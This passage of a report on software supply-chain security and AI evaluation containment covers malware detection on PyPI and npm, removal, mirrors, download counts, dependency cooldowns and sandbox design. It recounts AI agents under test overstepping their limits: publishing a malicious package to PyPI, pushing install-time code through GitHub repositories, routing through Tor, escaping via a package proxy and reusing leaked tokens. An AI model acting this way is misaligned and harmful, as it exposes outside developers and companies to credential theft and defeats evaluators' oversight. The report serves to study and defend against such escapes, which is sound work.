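|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, cautious setting | 91,949 releases in 37 days | 92 of 216 | 81 |
| Montaruli and colleagues, looser setting | the same releases | 180 of 216 | 781 |
| MalGuard, by Gao and colleagues | 64,348 packages in about five weeks | 113 | 31 |
| PyGuard, by Guo and colleagues | 8,249 packages in three months | 219 | at most 14 |

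Only Montaruli and colleagues estimated how much their detector missed. With the cautious setting, it missed more than half of the malicious packages. The looser setting caught 83% of them but raised nearly ten times as many false alarms. Catching 196 of the 216 malicious packages produced 9,152 false alarms, or almost 250 a day. The figure of 216 is a minimum because it includes only packages that this detector or someone else had identified.

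The results for MalGuard and PyGuard look better, but without the number of missed packages, we can't tell what share of malware would have got through. The PyGuard researchers also probably scanned only part of what appeared on PyPI in their three months in 2024, since PyPI gained more than 8,249 new projects in an average month of 2025. Both studies do show that scanners overlook malicious packages. All 113 of MalGuard's finds were new to its developers' sources, and none of PyGuard's 219 was in the two vulnerability databases its developers checked.

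False alarms are hard to avoid because legitimate and malicious packages use the same functions. An installer may download a file and run a command to compile a scientific library or to steal passwords. Of MalGuard's 31 false alarms, 25 were harmless test packages whose code made web requests and ran system commands. Older detectors produced more than 7,342 false alarms on the uploads that PyGuard scanned.

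### Why registries hesitate to block automatically

PyPI began a pilot of automatic scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives, according to Montaruli and colleagues. PyPI maintainers interviewed for earlier research could spare about 20 minutes a week for checking alerts. If each alert took a minute to check, false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week with the cautious setting and nearly two and a half hours with the looser one. The looser setting's false alarms would also compete for maintainers' time with reports from people who have already looked at the code.

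Wrongly blocking an upload also does more harm than raising a needless alert, because the blocked release might fix a security flaw that attackers are already using. PyPI currently leaves the scanning and much of the checking to outsiders. The PyGuard team, for example, reviewed every package by hand before reporting it, and PyPI confirmed and removed all 219. This keeps false alarms away from the administrators, but packages stay available while outsiders scan and check them.

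These objections have become weaker since 2020. A registry can now hold a suspect package and release it later, so a false alarm needn't destroy anything. The cautious setting produces about two false alarms a day, which seems tolerable when it also stops two or three malicious packages a day before anyone installs them. npm evidently reached a similar conclusion when it introduced its scan.

Detectors are improving too. Toda and Mori built one from several cooperating language models. It caught 98.4% of the malware in a collection of 3,000 packages and raised false alarms on 0.08% of the benign ones, though that rate is uncertain because it reflects only two false alarms among 2,500 benign packages. Detectors also tend to perform worse in use than on prepared collections. Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught about 95% of the malware in a standard collection, but an earlier version run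 on live uploads in late 2024 caught about 69% at the same false alarm rate.

Malware authors will also adapt. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious npm packages and found that 80.3% of the malware made no attempt to evade detection. The paper attributes this to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Now that npm scans everything, attackers have a reason to disguise their code, and detectors tuned on undisguised malware may catch less of it.

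### What removal does not undo

Deleting a package from a registry has no effect on machines that have already installed it. pip doesn't check whether PyPI has since withdrawn an installed package, and the files stay in place until someone deletes them. Even then, code that ran during installation may have left other changes on the machine.

Even if a registry deletes a malicious release within hours, attackers may later use credentials stolen by that release to publish another. According to PyPI, attackers could publish the malicious releases of litellm and telnyx because an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security tool, had exposed an upload token. The new releases then collected more credentials from the machines that installed them.

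Malicious packages may also remain on mirrors. A mirror is a copy of all or part of a registry on another server, which people use because it is closer or faster. If a mirror copies new packages but doesn't delete what the registry deletes, malware stays on it indefinitely.

In the same project that tested PyGuard, Guo and colleagues found over 4,500 malicious packages on six PyPI mirrors. They counted a package once for each mirror that carried it, so the number of different packages may be much smaller. Users had downloaded these leftover copies more than 200,000 times.

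Four of the mirrors, run by Tencent, Douban, Tsinghua University and BFSU, each held more than 1,000 malicious packages, while Huawei's held two and Aliyun's one. Mirrors can therefore avoid keeping malware that the registry has removed, presumably by copying its deletions promptly. Tencent and Tsinghua removed the packages after the researchers told them. Mirrors should also find it easier to keep up now, because PyPI's index publishes quarantine as a standard status that other software can read.

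npm's packages leave copies behind too. When npm removes a malicious package, it puts an empty placeholder version in its place, which warns anyone who looks the package up. The original files may survive elsewhere. To build their collection for the comparison of npm detectors, Guo and colleagues took the names of removed packages from public advisories and retrieved 4,547 malicious versions from mirrors. This was convenient for research, but any machine that installs from those mirrors could have got the same files.

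### Why an evaluator cannot count on removal

Removing a package from a registry can't keep an agent's actions inside the test environment, because removal begins only after the package has left it. The speed of removal depends on scanners, and on reporters and administrators who don't know that a test is running. The evaluator can speed up removal by reporting the package, but only after noticing the upload. Anthropic noticed the upload long after PyPI had removed the package.

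Removing one package may not end the exposure. Quarantine applies to a single project, so an agent that is still running can create another, as Mythos 5 was preparing to do when its session ended. A run of a day or more gives an agent time to replace its package several times, if each one stays available for the typical three hours.

The expected harm may be small, since the agent's package on PyPI apparently reached only security companies and the same could well happen again. But that outcome depended on the package's name and on scanners that recognised the code, neither of which was a safeguard the evaluator had put in place. Relying on removal also makes PyPI's one full-time safety employee and its volunteers partly responsible for the safety of a test they never agreed to take part in.

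## How quickly new packages are downloaded and run

The malicious litellm releases of March 2026 were on PyPI for 2 hours 32 minutes, and machines downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Mythos 5 published its package on 18 July, and pip downloaded it 19 times that day. The litellm count was higher mainly because litellm already had users, many of whose machines fetch its newest version automatically, while Mythos 5 had to start a new project with no users.

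### A new version of a popular package

litellm lets a program call many different language models through one interface. According to PyPI, machines install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, or about 1,700 times a minute. Some of those installations ask for an exact older version, and a malicious new release doesn't affect them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% take whatever version is newest. Multiplying the rate by this share and by the 152 minutes of exposure gives the number of downloads to expect:

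- at 40%, 1,700 × 0.40 × 152 ≈ 103,000
- at 50%, 1,700 × 0.50 × 152 ≈ 129,000

The reported 119,000 lies between the two and corresponds to a share of about 46%. PyPI seems to have derived the share from the total, so this isn't independent confirmation. Dividing 119,000 by the installs expected in 152 minutes gives 53% at 15 million installs a week and 39% at 20 million, close to the published range. The formula is more useful for cases where nobody has published a count.

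One such case is litellm's second compromise, on 21 October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the malicious release was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, or 103 minutes. At the March rate and share, that would mean 70,000 to 88,000 downloads. The true figure could be lower if users pinned their versions in response to the first attack.

The formula also shows the limits of a fast response. In March, the first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. If downloads came at a steady rate, machines had by then downloaded the malicious releases about 62,000 times, more than half the total. Quarantining the releases immediately would have prevented only the remaining downloads.

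Early accounts of the March attack gave much smaller numbers. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* said at least two hours. PyPI's later figure is more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records. By its timeline, nobody had reported the malware yet when FutureSearch's 46 minutes ended. FutureSearch's count is still useful for the part of the window it covers, when downloads averaged about 1,020 a minute. The average over the whole window was roughly 780, so an average rate is only a rough guide to any particular hour.

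Many of the people affected had probably never chosen to install litellm. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Anyone who newly installed one of those packages could get the malware too. The 88% is much higher than the 40–50% of installs that took the newest version, but it counts what packages allow rather than what people installed. A company can use a package that allows any version of litellm and still have a lock file that holds litellm to an old one. LiteLLM says that customers running its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, were unaffected because the image's dependencies were fixed. A lock file protects only the builds that use it, so a library author's lock file doesn't protect people who install the library.

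An agent with only its own new account can't cause an incident on this scale. It would need a maintainer's credentials, such as the API keys that OpenAI's agents tried to steal on RubyGems.

### A new package nobody has heard of

A package with no users still gets downloads from security companies' scanners and from mirrors, which routinely copy new files. An automated build may download the package because its configuration lists the same name, perhaps to refer to a company's internal package. People may also download it by mistake when they mistype a name or follow faulty instructions, like the setup document that Mythos 5 tried to exploit.

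Guo and colleagues' detector, PyGuard, found 219 malicious packages on PyPI between March and June 2024. These packages had 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of 180 each. This total excludes the 200,000 downloads from mirrors that the same researchers reported, which were of packages that PyPI had already removed.

The researchers list 28 of the packages individually. Dividing each count by the number of versions makes the figures look surprisingly alike:

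| Package | Versions | Downloads | Downloads per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `builderknower2` | up to 19 | 3,137 | about 165 |
| `builderknower` | up to 5 | 1,409 | about 282 |
| `utilitytools` | up to 8 | 1,152 | about 144 |
| `artifact-lab-3-package-e90915e1` | 3 | 466 | 155 |
| `rev0001q1` | 1 | 268 | 268 |
| `numberpy` | 1 | 249 | 249 |
| `booto3` | 1 | 108 | 108 |
| `bussardweg4av3` | 1 | 106 | 106 |
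| `thesis-package` | 1 | 84 | 84 |

Some people may have installed `numberpy` and `booto3` by mistake, because the names resemble those of the popular libraries numpy and boto3. But `bussardweg4av3`, which nobody would type by mistake, had almost as many downloads as `booto3`, and `rev0001q1` had more than `numberpy`. The packages with thousands of downloads mostly reached those totals because they had many versions. The 219 packages had 287 malicious versions in total, which averaged about 137 downloads each.

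The most likely explanation is that automated systems fetch every new release on PyPI, whatever its name, and account for most of these downloads. This is an inference, because Guo and colleagues don't break the downloads down by type of user. Two-thirds of the downloads came from the United States, which is consistent with scanners running in American data centres but also with American developers. Deliberate campaigns can get somewhat more downloads. The paper cites packages that the hacking group Lazarus published under misspelled names, which had 300 to 1,200 downloads each.

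If this explanation is right, each new version an agent publishes brings another round of installations. Mythos 5 published three versions. An agent that keeps correcting its package, as a programmer normally would, exposes more machines with each version, even if its intended target never installs anything.

Some names on the list suggest coursework or experiments rather than crime. Examples are `thesis-package`, the "lab 3" package and `testkaralpoc45654`, where "poc" probably stands for "proof of concept". These three had between 84 and 466 downloads, though their publishers may have assumed that nobody else would notice packages with such names. An evaluator would likewise be wrong to expect an agent's package to go unnoticed.

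### The downloads of the agent's package

Public records contain more detail about Mythos 5's package than Anthropic published. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a newsletter by a reporter who covered the incident, identifies the package as `mlflow-ui` and found the 19 pip downloads in PyPI's public statistics. According to PyPI's change log, PyPI quarantined the project within 18 minutes of its publication. Anthropic says the package was removed after about an hour. Both can be true if PyPI quarantined the project first and deleted it later, in which case the package could be installed for much less than an hour.

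The name `mlflow-ui` was also riskier than the fictional setting suggested, because MLflow is a real and widely used machine-learning tool, and someone looking for its user interface could plausibly guess that name. The real package, `mlflow`, had 778,243 downloads that day. Hakan calculates that if 1% of those downloads had gone to the agent's package instead, the malware could have collected about 7,800 sets of credentials within a day. That share is probably far too high, given that `numberpy` had only 249 downloads in total despite resembling one of the best-known Python libraries. But one such mistake would have been enough for the package to reach an ordinary developer, and leaving it up longer would have made that more likely.

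If Anthropic is right that all 15 machines belonged to security companies, no ordinary developer ran the package, but its obscurity did not prevent installations. The machines most likely to install an unknown package are scanners, which look for packages that nobody has vouched for.

A scanner can be a victim even though its owner installs malware on purpose and isolates it. As far as anyone has reported, 14 of the 15 machines were isolated and hardly count as victims, but the other leaked its owner's credentials. A company that agrees to inspect suspicious code has not agreed to let an AI agent into its systems. Scanners may also be unusually valuable targets, since a security company is likely to hold information about its customers.

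### Why a download is not an execution

A registry's logs record which file a program requested, but not whether anything then ran it. The two malicious litellm releases, for example, differed in when their harmful code ran. According to FutureSearch, version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, including during installation. Version 1.82.7 kept its harmful code in a module for running litellm as a server, and the code ran only when a program imported that module. A developer who installed 1.82.7 and used litellm only as an ordinary library would have downloaded the malware without running it.

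In FutureSearch's 46-minute window, 1.82.8 was downloaded 32,464 times and 1.82.7 14,532 times. Installing 1.82.7, which made up nearly a third of the downloads, was not enough to trigger the theft. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as an environment where the malware ran. That total is better read as a rough upper estimate, because pip can download a package without installing it and some of those environments would have been scanners' sandboxes.

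Most malware on PyPI resembles 1.82.8 in this respect. Among the packages that Guo and colleagues found, 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program imported them. A typical malicious package therefore attacks only if the machine that downloaded it also installs it. Mirrors generally store the file and pass it on without installing it, and a scanner that only reads code doesn't install it either. PyPI Stats' *pydantic-ai-litellm*, a page of download figures for one small package, carries a notice that counts "may include CI/CD and mirror traffic". CI/CD refers to the automated systems developers use to build, test and release software.

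These build systems also inflate the count, because many start each build on a clean machine. A project that builds 50 times a day may download the same package 50 times. Unlike a mirror's copies, these are real installations that can each run the malicious code, but they may all expose the same set of passwords from one company. The 119,000 downloads of litellm therefore don't represent 119,000 victims, and no one has published the number of organisations affected.

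Download counts can also be too low, because once a mirror or a company's caching proxy has a copy, any number of machines can install from it without appearing in PyPI's logs. For the agent's package, the two available numbers are close, with 19 pip downloads and 15 machines known to have run the code. One machine may have downloaded more than one of the three versions, which would explain the difference. A scanner with no internet connection could also have run the code without contacting the agent.

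After a release, the download count is a reasonable first indication of the scale of the damage, but it can't identify who needs a warning. In the agent's case, that information had to come from the connections the package made.

### Dependency cooldowns

Users can avoid most newly published malware by waiting to install new releases. A dependency cooldown is a setting that makes an installer or update tool ignore any release younger than a chosen age, usually a few days. The delay gives scanners and researchers a chance to find malware and the registry time to remove it.

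Most tools adopted cooldowns only recently, though the idea is older. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv among the package managers that added them in 2025 and 2026, along with Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. pip added the option in April 2026. Three days after releasing version 0.31 of a program called LLM, Willison (2026) asked pip for a release at least four days old, and pip installed version 0.30.

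A cooldown set in Dependabot delays the updates that Dependabot proposes, but has no effect on a developer who types `pip install`. PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine, so that it applies to every installation. The installer then also ignores a brand-new project for its first few days, so someone who tries to install `mlflow-ui` in its first hour gets an error message instead of malware.

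A three-day cooldown would have protected anyone using it from both litellm attacks and the telnyx attack, because PyPI stopped all of those releases within four hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an npm release that altered cryptocurrency addresses and stayed up for about two hours. That was quick for human responders, but update tools can bring a new release into a company's builds within minutes. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff, who reviewed ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A seven-day wait would have blocked those eight. Like the figures for removal times, these examples leave out malware that nobody has found.

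Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that some malware can outlast any waiting period, and that a package's age is a poor guide to its safety. Sonatype sells tools that block malicious packages, so it has a commercial reason to play down cooldowns, which are free. But it is right about the slow cases, since no practical cooldown would have stopped the PyPI package that stole Amazon credentials for more than three years before anyone found it.

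A cooldown also depends on other people installing new releases without waiting. PyPI received 13 reports about litellm from users, and FutureSearch says the attack became visible because a bug in the malware made infected machines start more and more copies of a process. If every user had waited three days, no user's machine would have misbehaved on the first day. Scanners would still have examined the release, and Sonatype says its own flagged it within seconds, so a cooldown would probably still serve its purpose if everyone used one. But discovery would then depend almost entirely on scanners, which miss some malware.

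Cooldowns have a more immediate drawback when a new release fixes a security flaw, because they keep the vulnerable version in use for several more days while attackers may already be exploiting it. *YUL* (2026), a paper on coding agents and outdated dependencies, points out that update tools already leave a large gap between a release and its adoption, and that cooldowns widen it. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, exempt security updates by default. pip and uv leave the exemption to the user, who can set the waiting period to zero for a particular installation but has to know that an urgent fix exists. PyPI therefore advises using cooldowns together with a scanner that checks installed packages for known flaws.

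Waiting three days to install updates is worthwhile for most users. They rarely need an ordinary update sooner, while a malicious one can steal every password on a machine in seconds. Users can still get urgent fixes early.

### Why cooldowns do not contain an evaluation

A cooldown on the machines that run a test also reduces evaluators' own risk of installing a malicious package. Software for testing language models tends to rely on libraries like litellm, and a testing team that installed the newest version of litellm on the morning it was compromised in March could have had its credentials stolen.

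A cooldown only affects what one machine installs, so setting one on the evaluator's machine doesn't protect strangers who install packages that the agent publishes. The evaluator can't configure those strangers' machines or find out which of them have a cooldown, and pip doesn't apply one unless the user asks for it.

The agent's package would have reached the same 15 machines even if every developer had used a cooldown, which delays the installation of new releases. Cooldowns work only if somebody inspects each release while everyone else waits, so a scanner that waited three days before looking at new uploads would be useless. The one company known to have suffered harm from the package was doing that inspection.

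## Closing the test environment to the internet

An agent can publish a package only if its traffic reaches a service that accepts packages from strangers. Evaluators control the network the agent runs on, but not registries, scanners or other people's installers. An evaluator has to decide whether the test needs internet access before choosing any other precaution.

### What a test gains from internet access

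Real attackers use the internet to download tools and to look up known flaws in the software they are attacking. A model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would in an attacker's hands, and its developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular, the company that built the environments in Anthropic's incidents, makes this case in *Addressing Recent Incidents* and calls controlled internet access "at times critical for realistic evaluations". AISI connected its cyber ranges for much the same reason.

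The argument is sound but incomplete, because internet access gives an agent several different things, and most of them have substitutes. Evaluators can install tools in advance or offer copies of packages inside the environment, and copy in manuals and lists of known vulnerabilities. Live services are harder to replace. To open an email account or persuade a stranger to run its code, an agent needs either the real thing or a convincing imitation. But evaluators shouldn't test those skills on the open internet anyway, because doing so involves people who never agreed to take part.

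Losing web search is more serious. A copied library is never complete, so a model that is good at finding obscure technical write-ups will do worse without the live web. This probably matters less in capture-the-flag tasks than elsewhere, because the target is usually fictional and the web has nothing about it. Most of the cyber evaluations Anthropic runs are meant to have no internet connection.

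The agents' legitimate target in AISI's July test was inside the range. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out that the prompt told the agents which networks they could attack, but nothing in the environment enforced that boundary. AISI could have kept most of the benefit of internet access by supplying the agents' tools another way.

Testing without internet access may understate a model's ability, but allowing access can also lead to overstating it. Some of AISI's agents, GPT-5.6 Sol among them, reused what other runs had left behind, including a GitHub access token that one agent had exposed on a public page. Their results therefore no longer showed what a model can do without that help.

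### From default access to justified access

AISI used to regard a missing internet connection as a shortcoming. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, it introduced its software for running agents' commands in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. It criticized existing products partly because they could prevent an agent from reaching the internet.

The guidelines that came with the toolkit divide isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use, host isolation stops it from breaking out of its machine, and network isolation controls what it can contact. In July, AISI had host isolation. Its agents ran in virtual machines separated from its other systems, and AISI says none tried to break out. It had no comparable network isolation, which Willison found the most surprising part of the incident. This kind of setup protects the evaluator from the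 agent but does not protect third parties.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and began requiring a justification for internet access in any evaluation. By 1 October it had tightened its controls and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI has cut internet access in capture-the-flag evaluations. In its later analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly.

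Changing the default matters because the default applies whenever nobody raises the question. AISI's outdated judgement about open access stayed in force because nobody had to renew it. If every evaluation needs its own justification, someone has to consider what the current model can do.

Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators, published on 31 August 2026, give one test of whether a justification for internet access is good enough. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need the internet. For its pre-release models, it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its declared scope. AISI's July setup would have failed this test. Its agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, and AISI noticed only three days later, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then contained the activity within about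 an hour.

An evaluator asking for an exception should also have to name what the agent needs from the internet and explain why a copy wouldn't be enough. "Realism" on its own is too vague, since it would justify access for almost any cyber evaluation.

### The rules for a closed environment

Anthropic's rules require an evaluation to run, by default, in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model, the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, and someone verifies all this before every evaluation. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules, and says it follows them internally. The rules don't cover customers who use released models with the safeguards on.

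Hardening matters because network rules are useless if the agent can take over the machine that enforces them. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let an agent out. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is generally harder to escape. AISI's toolkit supports both, and AISI recommends strong virtual-machine isolation for high-risk tests. AISI has since built a benchmark, described in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Since the summer, Anthropic has moved its own high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and used pre-release models to look for weaknesses in them.

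Blocking all egress, meaning all traffic that leaves the environment, protects against uses of the network that nobody foresaw. With this default-deny rule, the evaluator lists only the connections that the test needs, and everything else is blocked. If the evaluator forgets a necessary connection, the test breaks and somebody will notice and fix it. A blocklist requires the evaluator to think of every public service that an agent could misuse, and an omission has no visible effect until an agent uses that service.

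The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises organisations running AI agents to deny connectivity by default where possible and permit only required connections, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. Where a simple list of permitted connections is too coarse, the NCSC suggests service-aware proxies that can hold unusual traffic for manual approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and other national agencies, tells organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access. Both documents address ordinary use of agents, so looser rules would be hard to justify for a test that instructs an agent to attack with its filters off.

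The agent still has to communicate with the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers and receives requests through an API. Limiting the environment to this connection makes faults easy to recognise, because any traffic to another address is a mistake or an attempt to get out. It also rules out other services that an agent might exploit, such as the package proxy that OpenAI's models used to escape.

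In AISI's software, the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, sends commands in and reads the results, so the machine that runs the agent's commands doesn't need to contact the model. The controlling program is exposed to whatever comes back from the sandbox, and AISI says it is considering how an agent might attack it that way. The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, as DIGIT describes them, has no external access and a locally hosted model. Few outside evaluators could reach that level with an unreleased model, because the developer would have to give them the model itself.

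Keeping the API keys outside the sandbox prevents the agent from using them for anything else. An agent that can read a key could call the model outside the test, where nobody is watching, or leave the key for others, as AISI's agent did with its GitHub token. A small program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent never holds it. Anthropic's rule mentions only the model's keys, but the same reasoning applies to any real credential. For example, if an engineer had saved an upload token on a test machine, an agent could use it to publish to PyPI without signing up.

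These rules do not hide the operator's identity from the agent. In a separate experiment, AISI blocked all external access except internal proxies to language models and asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out where it was running. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name and mapped part of AISI's cloud infrastructure, partly from domain names in network settings and security certificates. None of this let the agent escape, but an agent that found a way out would already know a lot about the systems outside. Such details are therefore worth removing even from a closed environment.

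### Why blocking uploads to one registry is not enough

An evaluator worried about packages might prefer to block only uploads. PyPI receives uploads at a different address from the one that serves downloads, so a firewall could block the first and leave the second open. This would stop the simplest kind of upload to PyPI. It wouldn't work on npm, where publishing and installing use the same address, and it would leave every other registry open.

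An agent can also distribute a package without using a registry. In one of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories on GitHub, by Chaos Labs' count, and put malicious Python package data in some of them. *UK Cyber Test*, by the security company Socket, reports that Dependabot processed the repositories and ran the install-time code in at least 53 of its containers. GitHub builds these containers to run untrusted code, and AISI found no sign that the code got beyond them. But the code still ran outside the test environment, on more than three times as many machines as ran the PyPI package, and blocking PyPI's upload address would not have prevented this.

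Other agents in the AISI test offered code to an existing project and sent files through a transfer service. An evaluator who blocks each route only after discovering its use cannot prevent the first incident on each new one. Blocking addresses is also weak while an agent has any general internet access, because it can send its traffic through an intermediary. AISI's agent used the Tor anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

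Allowing only a few trusted sites is much safer than an open connection, but it doesn't fully solve the problem if those sites accept contributions. An evaluator who permits GitHub so that agents can download tools also gives them a place to publish. Blocking uploads while allowing downloads requires a control that can distinguish between them, and even a download request can carry information out in the address it requests. If the test can run without the connection, removing it is simpler and more reliable.

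### Checking the environment before a run

Anthropic says that before its incidents it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had no adequate process for verifying that configuration. It thinks carefully validating every internet path would have helped.

A check that the environment is sealed has to cover every machine the agent might take over, with whatever access it could gain there. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the task, and Anthropic says the misconfiguration affected machines that the model accessed as part of the evaluation. A tester who only tried to open a website from the agent's starting machine might have missed this. The check should also cover different kinds of traffic, since a firewall that blocks web pages may still let something else through.

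Such a check can find a fault that is very hard to spot in the records of runs. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to the incidents the company reported in July. Someone reading 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A direct test can find an open connection before the first run, because the connection exists whether or not an agent uses it.

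The check has to be run before every evaluation because environments change. An engineer may open a connection to install something and forget to close it, or a new version of a task may add a machine with different settings. A check run last month would miss either change. If the check ran automatically and a failure stopped the evaluation from starting, testers would not have to remember it.

A connection test finds network connections that someone left open, but not flaws that a capable agent could exploit. To find those flaws, Anthropic asks partners to have the tested model examine the sandbox before the evaluation, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape. Partners must instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox so that a model that escapes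 the first is still contained.

Anthropic recommends trying to escape the sandbox at length because evaluators may repeat a test hundreds or thousands of times. Suppose a model escapes in one run in 1,000 on average, and the runs are independent. Fifty trial runs would miss the flaw about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Over an evaluation of 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A handful of failed escape attempts is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox will hold, and even weaker evidence that it will hold against the next model, which may be better at finding flaws.

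### When a contractor builds the environment

These checks are easier to neglect when a company uses an outside contractor, because each can assume the other has done them. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have discovered their misunderstanding by testing the connection.

The same contractor's mistakes affected other developers. OpenAI says that Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident where models had been told they were offline but could reach the public internet. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* says that Meta reported another case on 6 August, in which its model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Irregular traces most of the issues it found to internet access controls. Using a specialist gives developers more varied tests than they could build alone, but when several developers use the same specialist, a single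 weak procedure can expose them all.

Even after the discovery, Anthropic had trouble establishing which environments had been open. Its July review missed a set of records from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found these records in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside its cyber evaluations, and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. Logging each environment's network settings from the start would have made much of this search unnecessary.

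Anthropic has said it will approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and has promised more rigorous checks on its contractors. That is the right attitude for a developer, which knows the most about the model and decides whether to switch off its safeguards. The contractor still needs to be careful, since it controls the machines and is often the only one able to test them from inside.

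The August rules assign the escape trials to the partner and require someone to verify the configuration before each evaluation, without specifying who. A partner's commitment to keep the environment closed would not have been enough in July, when both companies believed it was closed. The two companies should agree in writing on which connections the test permits and who checks them, and the developer should see the results from each machine before it gives the partner access to the model.

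## Supplying packages through mirrors and proxies

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran in test environments with no direct internet access. They escaped through the caching proxy that let them install packages. This kind of server fetches packages from a real registry on request and keeps copies. An evaluator who has blocked every other connection still has to decide how to supply packages.

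The table lists the main options from most to least isolated, with PyPI as the example.

| Option | What happens when the agent installs a package | How updates arrive | Storage | Live outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages built into the machine image | The tool is already there, and other requests fail | Evaluator rebuilds the image | Chosen packages only | None |
| Folder of approved files | pip installs from the folder, and other requests fail | Evaluator adds files | Chosen packages only | None |
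| Offline mirror, full or partial | A local web server sends the stored file | Evaluator carries new files in | Up to 43.6 TB | None |
| Caching proxy | The proxy sends its copy or fetches one from PyPI | Automatically | Whatever agents have requested | Yes |

### Fixed sets of packages

The most isolated option is to install every tool while building the disk image from which each test machine starts. Changing the tools means rebuilding the image, so all runs of one version of a test get the same software, and their results are easier to compare. But the evaluator has to predict what the agent will need, and if a library is missing, a low score may reflect the omission more than the agent's skill.

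A folder of approved files gives the agent more choice. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* describes how to prepare one with pip. On a machine with internet access, the evaluator runs `pip wheel`, which collects the requested packages and builds them into wheels. Someone can check each file before the evaluator copies the folder into the test environment. The options `--no-index` and `--find-links` then make pip look in the folder instead of on PyPI.

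Any install-time code in a source distribution runs on the machine that builds the wheels, so this machine should hold no valuable credentials. Only the closed network keeps the agent away from PyPI, because the agent can leave out the `--no-index` option.

### Offline mirrors

A mirror answers install requests as PyPI does, but serves the files from a local disk. The standard program for mirroring PyPI, bandersnatch, saves the registry's index pages and package files in ordinary folders. When an agent runs `pip install`, pip requests the project's page, reads the list of files and downloads one. According to bandersnatch's *Serving your Mirror*, any web server that can deliver simple pages and files works. The test environment therefore needs only the stored files and a basic web server, and bandersnatch stays outside it.

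A full mirror is large but affordable for a well-funded evaluator. PyPI put its total size at 43.6 TB at the start of August 2026, which fits on a handful of large hard disks. In May 2024 PyPI had put the figure at 21.0 TB, so the registry has grown by more than 0.8 TB a month. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the first copy would take at least four days:

43.6 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 349,000 seconds

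It would probably take longer in practice, because bandersnatch operators are supposed to run only one to three downloads at a time to avoid overloading PyPI. The figure also covers only Python. An evaluator who wants npm and RubyGems as well has to store those separately.

Leaving out the 100 largest projects would save only about 8.2 TB, or 19% of the total. Six projects that publish nightly test builds of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, take up 1.76 TB, and few hacking tests would need them. But the remaining 35 TB is spread over more than 700,000 projects, at about 50 MB each. To shrink the mirror substantially, the evaluator has to start from a list of projects to include.

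bandersnatch's *Mirror filtering* describes ways to do this. The operator can list projects by name, supply the requirements files that Python programs use to declare what they need, or keep only the latest few releases of each project. Other filters exclude files for Windows or macOS, or projects above a certain size. These filters can cause failed installations. Keeping only recent releases breaks any package that requires an older one, and a list of names is only useful if it also covers every dependency. A project that grows past the size limit stops receiving updates, though its old files remain.

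A well-chosen partial mirror can be very small. *From bandersnatch*, part of the documentation for the competing program velodex, says that most mirrors serve a working set thousands of times smaller than PyPI. Even a thousandth of PyPI is only 44 GB. The documentation has a promotional purpose, but the estimate is plausible because most PyPI projects have few users.

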